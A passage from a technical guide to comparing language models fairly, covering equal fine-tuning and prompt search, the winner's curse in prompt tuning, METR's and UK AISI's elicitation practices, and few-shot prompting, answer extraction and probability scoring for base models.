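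The choice of models and benchmarks probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and it is easier to rank such a group consistently than a shortlist of close rivals. Agreement on a shortlist could therefore be well below 0.76, although the range of models can't explain the rise from 0.52 to 0.76, because the models were the same both times. Zhang and colleagues also dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, and the method may work worst on these. Nearly all the remaining benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the results are weak evidence about long written answers or agents.

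### Objections to equal fine-tuning and to shared prompts

Most users never fine-tune a model, which is the obvious objection to equal fine-tuning. They use a chatbot as it is, so they benefit if its developer has already given it relevant training. In the preprint of Train-before-Test, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommended making the method a default part of benchmarking. The ICLR version makes a narrower and better claim, that the method complements ordinary testing and is useful mainly to people choosing a model to adapt.

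Some commercial developers also make it hard to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that the developers are at fault, and that wider use of the method would give them a reason to make fine-tuning easier. It might, but an evaluator who needs an answer this month still has no score for the closed model. The practical solution is to run two comparisons, one of the open models after equal fine-tuning and another of all the models under equal search, and to keep the results in separate tables.

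Even when every model gets the same training data, someone has to choose that data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A gap that large could easily change a ranking if the chosen dataset happened to suit one model family.

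Wang and Heckel propose an alternative that needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practises on that example by trial and error, then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, it earns a reward whenever its response matches the one it gives most often. Changing the first example moved the MATH500 score by less than a point. Because practising on the test questions could give a model an unfair advantage, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it doesn't help with closed models.

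Shared prompts face the opposite complaint, that they favour whichever model they happen to suit. OpenAI made this kind of complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness, and the chess study supports it for prompts. Lesort and colleagues took the tuned prompt that had helped Flash Lite most and gave it to seven other models, and five of them got worse. An evaluator who used that prompt for every model could truthfully report identical treatment while giving Flash Lite a large advantage. But another model's tuned prompt improved the scores of all seven others, so testers can look for a shared prompt that works reasonably well across model families.

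### Choosing a standard

The choice should follow from what the reader of the result is going to do.

1. Decide how that reader will use the model. For people who will type plain requests, use a shared setup. For a team that will tune its prompts, use equal search, and for a team that will train the model further, use equal fine-tuning.
2. Fix the scoring before running any model, and apply it to all of them.
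3. Test the part of the standard that somebody had to choose. With a shared setup, try two or three reasonable prompts. With equal search, state the unit of effort and ask whether another unit would change the result. With equal fine-tuning, try a second training set.
4. If the order changes, report both orders and what each one depends on.

Three models from the chess study show how much the first step can matter. Every model began with the same one-sentence instruction to find the best move. Lesort and colleagues then ran automatic prompt-tuning methods on each model, using 559 puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing.

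| Model | Solved with the shared prompt | Solved with its best prompt | Cost per 1,000 calls, shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 31.9% | 32.7% | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.7% (no method helped) | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | $0.17 |

Flash Lite went from last to first. The search was not perfectly equal, because each tuning method ran at its recommended settings rather than on a fixed budget. A larger Gemini model also wrote the new instructions, which might have favoured Flash Lite because it is from the same family. That is unlikely to be the main reason for its rise, since two methods that only added solved examples, without the larger model's help, raised its score by 6 and 7 points.

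The new first place is less certain than it looks in the table. The best prompts were chosen by their scores on the test puzzles themselves, which favours lucky results, and 559 puzzles are too few to separate 33.9% from 32.7%. But Flash Lite clearly caught up. A company that plans to tune its prompts should choose it, because it solves about as many puzzles at roughly a tenth of the price. Tuning makes Flash Lite's prompts longer, which adds to the cost, but the company can check how much before it buys. For an app that will send only the plain instruction, the first column is the right comparison, and there Flash Lite is about five points behind.

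## Running an elicitation experiment

Evaluators can avoid the lucky results that the chess study's method favoured by tuning a model's setup on some items and scoring it on others they have never used.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, summarises a checklist it uses in its own work. Researchers first establish a baseline score, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot study. They also keep items used for tuning out of the final test. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds suggested numbers and refers readers to the UK checklist for details. None of this is a settled standard. The Network's guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark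 Evaluations* (2026) asked for comments on which practices were established and which were still emerging.

### Exploratory, tuning and evaluation items

The Network suggests dividing the test items into three groups that do not overlap:

1. The exploratory set has only 2 to 5 items. Evaluators read the model's answers to these by hand and try out ideas.
2. The tuning set typically has 70–80% of the items. Evaluators use it to compare prompts, settings and tools.
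3. The evaluation set has the remaining 20–30%. Evaluators do not look at it until tuning is over, and they use it only for the final score.

Small runs come first, to catch bugs before they waste money. The Network recommends checking early scores against published ones, since a provider may be serving a faulty or degraded copy of the model. It suggests using the exploratory set for this check, but its five items are far too few. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, the standard error of its score is about 22 points on five items and 5 points on a hundred tuning items.

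The percentages are a rule of thumb, and according to a footnote in the Network's guidance, absolute size usually matters more. On a benchmark with 250 items, an 80/20 split leaves 50 for evaluation. A score of 60% then has a 95% margin of error of nearly 14 points either way, which is too wide to separate models with similar scores. On a benchmark with 5,000 items, the same split puts 4,000 in the tuning set, far more than most searches need.

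For a comparison, it makes more sense to size the evaluation set first. If exactly one of the two models is right on about 20% of items, then by the formula from the hospital example, a 5-point lead measured on about 300 evaluation items has a 95% margin of 5 points. The remaining items can be used for tuning.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses roughly the opposite proportions. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing and adjusting a harness on a small tuning set, then running every task in a larger evaluation set six times. A small tuning set is probably enough because the record of one long task can reveal a bug that affects all the others. An automated search that uses only right and wrong answers gets much less information from each item, so it needs more of them.

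Evaluators should log every configuration they try, including the ones they discard, and note what they changed, why, and how the score moved. UK AISI's researchers report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. In a comparison, the log also shows how many tries each model had. A reader who sees only the winning prompt can't tell how many attempts were made, and the more there were, the more of the winning score is likely to be luck.

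### Deciding which failures to fix

A tuning score shows how often a model fails, but evaluators have to read the transcripts to judge how many of those failures a better setup would prevent. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 post about UK AISI's methods, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't indicate what further engineering would achieve.

In 2024, METR published guidelines for handling model failures. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, so it is weak evidence about the model's ability. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off failure is easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix may make the model worse at other tasks.

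| Kind of failure | Examples | On the tuning set | On the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions; the model submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, repair and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Make a serious attempt to fix them | Leave them as failures |
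| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; it uses one tool too often and another too little | Fix at least the most important ones, or treat them as spurious | Leave them as failures, unless the team chose to treat them as spurious |

METR suggests recognising spurious behaviour by asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. A spurious mistake should also recur in the same direction. For example, a model probably needs a hint if it always underestimates its task's difficulty, but it may have a real weakness if it errs in both directions.

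Repairing failures on the evaluation set would normally be a serious breach of the rules. METR allows it because its guidelines are meant for estimating what a model could do after moderate further work, which is what matters when the ability is dangerous. METR recommends that an outside reviewer read the failed runs and confirm that the team was right to leave them as failures. In a comparison, a team that repairs only its own model's failures inflates that model's lead. It should make the same repairs for the other model and also look for spurious successes, such as those from a grader that accepts wrong answers.

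METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using them, and had no experimental evidence that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to fixes as expected. The boundaries between them are blurry. For example, METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but giving up on an approach too easily as a trade-off.

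METR's published practice in 2026 still includes fixing spurious failures on a tuning set before the main run. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) gives an example from a comparison of harnesses. A researcher read the transcripts for tasks on which a new harness did much worse than the usual one, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs.

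Bugs like this can hide a large effect. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. A software defect stopped many of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, mainly in the two harnesses where it did best on the harder questions. The choice of harness changed Opus's score on those questions by 14 points when the stopped runs were counted as wrong answers, and by 28 points when the affected runs were left out. These cases support METR's advice to find and fix bugs, but they don't test whether the line between real failures and trade-offs is in the right place.

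### How luck inflates the best of many tries

Even when nothing is broken, the best of several setups tends to score higher than it deserves, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 200 tuning items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors were independent, the winning prompt would therefore score about 65%, which is 5 points too high.

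The errors aren't independent, because every prompt faces the same items. An unusually easy set of items raises all ten scores together and doesn't help any prompt win. Only items on which the prompts disagree can do that. If exactly one of any two equally good prompts is right on a share d of the n items, then

expected luck of the winner ≈ κ × √(d / 2n)

where κ is 1.03 for the best of 4 prompts, 1.54 for the best of 10 and 2.51 for the best of 100. Independent errors at 60% accuracy would mean d = 0.48, which gives the 5 points again. With d = 0.20, the luck falls to 3.4 points.

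| Prompts tried | 50 tuning items | 200 tuning items | 1,000 tuning items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 6.9 points | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 11.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |

All figures in the table use d = 0.20. Going from 10 prompts to 100 increases the effect of luck by about 60%, while quadrupling the number of tuning items halves it. A team that plans a long search should therefore use a larger tuning set.

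Now suppose the team tries ten prompts on model A but only one on model B, and both models have a true accuracy of 60% with an average prompt. The next table shows the scores the team would see on average, first if all prompts are equally good, then if the prompts' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Case | A, best of ten prompts | B, one prompt | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
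| Equally good prompts, scored on the tuning items | 63.4% | 60.0% | 3.4 points |
| Equally good prompts, scored on fresh items | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Prompts of varying quality, scored on the tuning items | 65.8% | 60.0% | 5.8 points |
| Prompts of varying quality, scored on fresh items | 63.7% | 60.0% | 3.7 points |

When the prompts are equally good, A's lead is entirely luck, and rescoring the winning prompt on fresh items removes it. When the prompts vary in quality, rescoring removes only about 2 of the 5.8 points. The other 3.7 are a real gain from a better prompt, but B might have gained as much from nine more tries, so in the earlier algebra they are part of B's shortfall. Rescoring does not correct for this difference in effort.

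A score on fresh items is also subject to chance, though it is no longer biased towards either side. If one model is right and the other wrong on 30% of items, the lead measured on 200 fresh items has a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 percentage points either way.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in practice. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new versions. The program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang then tested the instructions on 600 held-out items. When the fixed set had 16 items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1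 to 5 points.

After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse, and only 4–39% improved them, depending on the model and task. A program that kept whichever version scored higher therefore often kept a harmful change. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules, such as accepting a rewrite only if it also scored higher on a second half of the items, but over whole runs these did no better than the simple rule. However, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items not used in the search removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

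Most of these experiments used small models and short-answer tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents. The winner's curse should still apply, because it comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores, and agent benchmarks often have fewer tasks to average out the noise.

### Giving two models the same effort

Teams can count elicitation effort in configurations, staff time or compute, and each measure can hide an advantage for one model.

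Configurations are the easiest to count. Starace gave all five models the same three harnesses and three attempts at each question. One harness split the work among a planner, an actor that carried out the steps and a rater that reviewed progress. On the harder questions, the Claude models did better with this harness than with the basic one, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, so a team that tried only one harness could have favoured either group. The basic harness also had different web tools, so the division of labour may not explain the whole difference. Counting configurations works less well when they are nearly alike, because trying ten rewordings of one sentence is a much narrower search than trying ten different harnesses.

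Staff time matters more for agents, because building a good harness takes days of reading transcripts and fixing tools. Models often get unequal amounts of this time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its study of the length of tasks agents can complete, and did lighter work for the rest. Even equal hours can favor A if the engineer has spent a year with its predecessors and already knows much about how A behaves. To reduce this advantage, the same people can work on both models and test every fix that helps one model on the other. A team that makes one of the models should, if it can, find someone who knows the rival well.

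Compute covers the tokens or money that a team spends on tuning, as distinct from the token budget during the test itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, treat this spending as part of what the evaluation measures. For model j and tuning budget B, they define

θj(B) = expected score on new items of the setup that a search costing B returns

Each model then has a curve of score against budget instead of a single score. Model A may lead at a budget of $10 and model B at $1,000, so a buyer needs to look at the budget closest to its own. The evaluators should choose which budgets to compare before seeing the results, because otherwise they could report only the one where their favourite does best.

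Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose SIREN, a method that starts with the shortlist of setups from a finished search. It repeatedly divides a separate pool of items in two, uses one part to weight the setups and the other to score them, and averages the results. In tests on eleven open models, using the winning setup's score from the search could lead to a different conclusion from SIREN's about whether tuning had beaten the default. SIREN's error ranges treat the shortlist as fixed, so they don't account for the possibility that a second search would have found a better one. If a search takes few resources, a team should run it several times for each model and report how much the results vary.

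For most comparisons, it is reasonable to set the same limits on configurations and staff hours for every model, and to record the compute used. If one model has already had months of work, the team can either do comparable work on the others or disclose the difference.

### Automated prompt search

Automated prompt optimisation makes it easier to put equal effort into every model, because a program can run the same search on each one. In a typical method, a language model reads examples of failures and writes new instructions, and the program keeps the versions that score higher on the tuning set. The searches can be cheap. Lesort and colleagues ran 141 of them on eight models, along with 24 baseline tests, for about $800 in total.

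Some of those searches failed to improve on the original prompt, so one failed search is weak evidence that a better prompt wouldn't raise a model's score. Better prompts also usually cost more to use. Tuning raised the cost of running the test for every model except Muse Spark, which may be an exception because tuning made its long reasoning more efficient. A comparison of tuned models should therefore report running costs alongside scores.

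The choice of search method and of the model that writes the prompts may also favour one side. Sadjoli and colleagues used two search methods and a single model to criticise and improve the prompts, and they acknowledge not exploring others. A simple manual prompt is also worth including as a baseline for the search, since a plain request for reasoning did almost as well as search in tests by Aali and colleagues.

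A search program's final score is particularly unreliable. Hu and Tang tested two established optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with 16 items for choosing prompts. GEPA's reported gain was too high by as much as 26 points, and MIPROv2's by as much as 7. A program that uses only scores also can't distinguish a weak prompt from a broken tool, so someone still has to read the transcripts.

### When to stop

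A team that hasn't decided in advance when to stop elicitation will be tempted to stop once its own model is ahead and to continue while that model is behind. The plan should therefore set the same stopping rule for every model.

Under METR's guidelines, the team continues elicitation until it has fixed every spurious failure on the tuning set and dealt with all the major kinds of failure. If new kinds keep appearing, it may stop after dealing with the five most important causes. This rule suits agents because their transcripts contain enough detail to identify causes.

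For prompt searches, the simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as 30 configurations per model. A team can also stop when the score levels off, if it allows for luck. With 200 tuning items and d = 0.20, going from 10 equally good prompts to 20 raises the expected best score by 0.7 points, so a gain of half a point is no reason to continue. Stopping when the score levels off gives more tries to a model that keeps improving, which is fair if the same rule applies to both models, but the report should give the number of tries each one had.

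Several signs suggest that a team has stopped eliciting too early. METR's list includes low scores on easy tasks, and a new model that follows instructions or uses tools less reliably than its predecessors. Another sign is very uneven scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. This may happen because the task is ambiguous or the harness sometimes crashes.

The best check is for somebody else to try to raise the score. METR's guidelines recommend this, and METR partially did it in 2026 when it tested Claude Code and Codex, the programming harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, against its general-purpose default harnesses. METR resampled the results to allow for chance. Claude Code beat the default harness for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat the default for GPT-5 in 14.5%, so there was no sign that the default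 harnesses had held either model back.

That doesn't rule out a better harness. Claude Code and Codex are mostly designed for working with a person who checks in, and METR's versions had minor flaws. For example, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user. The result also doesn't extend to all tasks, since Opus's score depended heavily on the harness in Starace's study.

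The main sign of too much tuning is a score that falls sharply between the tuning set and the evaluation set. Some drop is normal, and the luck formula gives a rough estimate of its size. After ten prompts on 200 items, a 3-point drop is unremarkable, but a 12-point drop suggests that the setup depends on quirks of the tuning items or that the evaluation set is much harder. METR advises comparing the kinds of failure in the two sets and testing a less heavily tuned version of the setup. If that version does better on the evaluation set, the extra tuning has probably done harm. But choosing it for that reason turns the evaluation set into another tuning set, so the team needs new items for its final score.

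## Prompting base models with solved examples

Base models need a different kind of elicitation because they often continue a question instead of answering it. They may also give the right answer in a format the scoring program can't read, or give it and then write new questions until they reach the token limit.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 maths questions with no surrounding text, then used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each response answered the question or merely continued it. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. It answered more often when the question was placed in a template (fixed text around the question) that described a conversation between a user and an assistant.

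A stray space at the end of a prompt can change how a base model continues it. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is", which a base model continues with "Paris". With a space after "is", it continues with a distance from Spain in kilometres. Llama models normally treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so in their training text a separate space mostly comes before a number.

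### One question in three forms

| Form | What the model receives | What the score depends on, besides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "What is the capital of Peru?" | Whether the model tends to follow a question with an answer |
| Few-shot prompt | "What is the capital of Chile? Santiago. What is the capital of Kenya? Nairobi. What is the capital of Peru?" | Whether the model picks up the pattern |
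| Chat-formatted prompt | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn | Whether training included those markers |

If a base model fails to name a country's capital when given only the question, but succeeds when the prompt includes a few solved examples, the failure was not due to missing knowledge. The chat format suits an instruction-tuned model, but a base model's training data may never have included the markers that separate user and assistant turns.

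The best prompt format is hard to predict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, scored 69.0% on MATH500 when given only the question, 61.6% with four solved examples, 50.6% in Qwen's own chat format, and 0.0% in the template that had helped DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data, and warns that they may not represent base models in general. Evaluators should therefore test the bare question even when it looks pointless, because a model that nearly always answers it already behaves like one trained to answer questions.

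### Choosing the examples

Published tests have used anywhere from 0 to 25 examples on the same benchmark. In *OLMES*, an Allen Institute for AI standard for testing base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) use five for each task and argue that more rarely make a meaningful difference. Five is a sensible default for multiple-choice questions, but not for every task. When Shrivastava and colleagues asked a base model to judge solutions to maths problems, accuracy kept rising up to 16 examples. More examples can also lower a score, as *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) found on a task that required linking facts. A team can try a few different numbers of examples on the tuning set and log them like any other configuration.

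The solved examples should come from the benchmark's training set, not from the evaluation items. Gu and colleagues picked theirs by hand, gave every model the same ones, and balanced the correct answers across the options. If four of the five correct answers are A, a model may choose A more often for reasons unrelated to the question.

In preliminary tests for *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a benchmark on physics data, models also sometimes copied an example's answer instead of working out their own. *CME-SpectrumBench* uses only examples whose answers differ from the question's, so copying can't earn points. Copying still lowers the score, so evaluators should count the copied answers before concluding that the model can't do the task.

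The order of the examples also affects the score. Five examples have 120 possible orders, and *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) averages over all of them. A method that takes less compute is to draw several random sets of examples and report the average and spread of the scores. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses five draws.

For maths, the examples usually include worked reasoning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, used eight worked examples for GSM8K and five ordinary ones for most other tasks. A gain from worked examples may come from formatting rather than reasoning. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in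 a box (a typesetting command from maths papers), and the program could miss it. Once the program read the box, recent models did as well or better with no examples, though older models such as Llama 2 7B still gained from them. All of these models were instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show that base models can do without worked examples.

### Stopping the model and finding its answer

A base model that has just seen five questions and answers will often answer the sixth and then invent a seventh. If the scoring program takes the last number in the output, it will grade the answer to the invented question. The harness should therefore stop the model at whatever separates the examples, usually a blank line. If the worked reasoning itself contains blank lines, a distinctive separator is safer. The token limit also needs checking. Lyu (2026) left one small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, out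 of *Same Answer, New Box* because nearly all its responses ran to the 2,048-token limit and the answers were unreadable.

Lyu's main experiment measured how much the extractor, the program that finds the answer in a model's response, affects a comparison. It used released pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained further by reinforcement learning on maths. Both models in a pair answered the same questions once, and several extractors scored the same stored responses. The next table shows the trained model's lead over Qwen2.5-7B on 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge.

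| Where the extractor looks | Trained model's lead |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | 30.6 points |
| In a box or in a stated answer such as "the answer is B" | 9.8 points |
| In a box first, then for letters in the text | 1.0 point |
| On a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The base model mostly stated its answers in the text, while the trained model put more of them in boxes. Across four such pairs with 7-billion-parameter models, the trained models led by an average of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside maths when scored with extractors copied from public code. With Lyu's own extractor, which reads both forms, the lead was 4.0 points. In the pooled results, answer format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses without knowing which model wrote them, so the result is unlikely to be due to Lyu's extractor alone.

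The effect varies between models. In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for about 2% of the gain (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%), partly because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. Evaluators therefore have to check each model rather than subtract a standard amount for format from a published lead.

Format instructions can themselves cause failures. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reused a prompt that told models to give the answer as a box containing the word ANSWER, and Qwen3-8B did this literally in 43.8% of its responses.

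### Scoring the probability of each option

Evaluators can avoid having to extract an answer by scoring probabilities instead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared two formats for doing this. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options, and the letter the model rates most probable counts as its answer. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the options, and the most probable option text counts.

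The cloze format needs a correction for length, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.2, and a three-token answer has probability 0.5 at each step, or 0.125 overall. The short answer wins on raw probability. Dividing the logarithm by the number of tokens gives −1.61 for the short answer and −0.69 for the long one, so now the long one wins. Another correction compares the answer's probability with and without the question:

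score = ln [ P(answer given the question) / P(answer given only "Answer:") ]

This helps when the right answer contains words the model would seldom write in any context. Gu and colleagues tested four ways of scoring on 15 base models and chose one to use for each benchmark.

The choice between lettered and cloze formats has a larger effect. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. The eight weakest models scored barely above chance with letters but clearly above it with cloze. Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through training. It could not use the lettered format on MMLU until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although cloze scoring had already detected some knowledge by then.

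Published comparisons have mixed cloze scoring with letter scoring. On a public leaderboard that used cloze scoring, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B had nearly equal scores on ARC-Challenge, 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta used letter scoring and reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both evaluations used 25 examples, so "25-shot ARC-Challenge" can refer to either method.

The better format depends on the task as well as the model. Lee and colleagues ran 22 models without solved examples. On ARC-Challenge, letters scored 77.8% and cloze 41.5%, while on HellaSwag, cloze scored 70.8% and letters 34.4%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely next sentence in a short account, which is close to what a language model does in training. Adding ten solved examples narrowed these gaps but often didn't close them.

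OLMES therefore runs both formats on every model and keeps the better score, so each model gets the same search over two setups. If the two formats are equally good, the winner's curse formula shows that this inflates the score by only about 0.6 points with 1,000 questions and d = 0.20.

Probability scoring can mislead with instruction-tuned models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on ARC-Challenge. With probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point, so most of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring.

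For a weak base model, probability scoring is often the only method that detects any ability. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) found that, for smaller models, comparing the probabilities of whole sentences worked better than asking the model about the sentences, though asking sometimes worked better for larger models. For tasks that need several steps of reasoning, evaluators have to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, because scoring only the probability of the final answer leaves out any benefit from that reasoning.

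### The labels behind a few-shot prompt

A prompt with only five solved examples may still depend on hundreds of other labelled items, if those items were used to choose the examples and the wording around them. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the tester has only the labels in the prompt.

To measure how far prompts chosen without further labels fall short of the best ones, Perez and colleagues tested nine models, up to the size of GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces. For each kind, they had five examples and about 12 candidate prompts. One method of choosing a prompt was cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the other four help the model predict it. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. Luck probably accounts for part of that gap, because Perez and colleagues appear to have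 identified the best prompts by their scores on the test items. But for most model sizes, the chosen prompts also beat a randomly chosen one only about 56% of the time.

Their remedy is to count all the labels. If a team uses 500 labelled items to choose a prompt with five examples, the fair baseline is ordinary supervised training on all 505. A team comparing two models can fairly use 500 labels to tune both prompts, as long as it doesn't describe the result as learning from five examples.

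Examples also do two jobs at once, showing what the task looks like and supplying correct answers. Giving them random labels separates these. Shrivastava and colleagues tried this on true-or-false tasks, with half the labels True and half False, and calculated

share recovered = (random labels − no examples) / (true labels − no examples)

Across three datasets, random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the gain from true ones. For picking the better of two chatbot responses, one example with a random label came within a point of many examples with true labels. For checking maths solutions, random labels levelled off at about 61%, while true labels reached 68%. On a fourth dataset, where the task was to guess the gender of blog authors, random labels did worse than no examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes the random-label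 prompt as a standard baseline, with true labels as the ceiling.

### The baselines in Unsupervised Elicitation

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tests Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses no outside labels, against several baselines. ICM has a base model label the training items itself. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The base model then learns from those labels, either as examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

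| Baseline | How Wen and colleagues set it up | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot base model | An optimised prompt that Anthropic had used to make base models behave like assistants | What the model shows without task examples |
| Zero-shot chat model | A commercial chat model with an instruction only | Whether ordinary post-training already brings out the ability |
| True labels | As many examples as fit in the prompt (160 on one task), or fine-tuning | How far correct labels can take the base model |
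| Human labels | The same, with labels from ordinary annotators | What a team would get from labels it could realistically collect |

The tasks were checking solutions to GSM8K problems, checking answers to TruthfulQA questions (which invite common misconceptions), and picking the more helpful and harmless of two responses from the Alpaca dataset. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on labels from GPT-4o.

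| Task | Zero-shot base model | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | True or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

ICM nearly matched true labels on two tasks and beat human labels on the third. It also beat the chat models by a wide margin. The baselines support some of these conclusions better than others.

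The comparison with true labels is the most informative, because both versions start from the same base model and use the same kind of training. But its result depends on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues used roughly 2,000 to 2,500 training items per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained around 10 points, while the simple label-free methods they tested mostly gained nothing. They did not test ICM at that size.

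The human labels for Alpaca came from one annotator per item, while the test answers were the majority vote of four. More careful human labelling might therefore have eliminated ICM's 2.5-point lead over the human labels.

The chat baseline is the weakest. ICM gave the base model about 2,000 items from the task to learn from, while the chat model had only an instruction. The chat model's lower score could mean that post-training failed to bring out an ability, or only that the model had seen no examples of the task. Giving it the same examples would have distinguished between these explanations.

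The zero-shot base model scored close to chance, so a method could look impressive by comparison even if it taught the model only the format. A few-shot prompt with random labels would have been a better baseline. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the prompts in the ICM code ended in a stray space, and that removing it helped random-label prompts more than zero-shot ones.

Shrivastava and colleagues report two further problems with ICM itself. They say that on TruthfulQA, the check for contradictions used the true labels to decide which answers had to agree, which gave ICM some outside information. They also couldn't reproduce the Alpaca result with the published code. The accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. Wen and colleagues report that a member of their team replicated the findings on another model with separate code, so the disagreement is unresolved.

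One of their extra controls deserves wider use. They added random errors to the true labels until these were only as accurate as ICM's, and ICM's labels still worked better. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses this control in later tests of ICM, with the same example items in every condition so that only the labels differ.

### A base model with examples against a tuned model without

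Papers often compare a base model prompted with solved examples to a tuned model given only an instruction. One reason to do this is that each model gets the task in the form that suits it. The comparison may be unfair, though, because the examples also contain correct answers, which might have helped the tuned model too.

Some tuned models do gain from examples. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. The boundaries between neighbouring levels are partly conventional, and examples probably convey them better than an instruction does. Cheng and colleagues found no such gain on maths in recent models, and *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises against giving R1 examples for complex tasks. Finding out whether examples help a tuned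 model therefore requires testing it with and without them.

Suppose that test gives these scores:

| Model | Instruction only | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 70% |
| Tuned | 72% | 80% |

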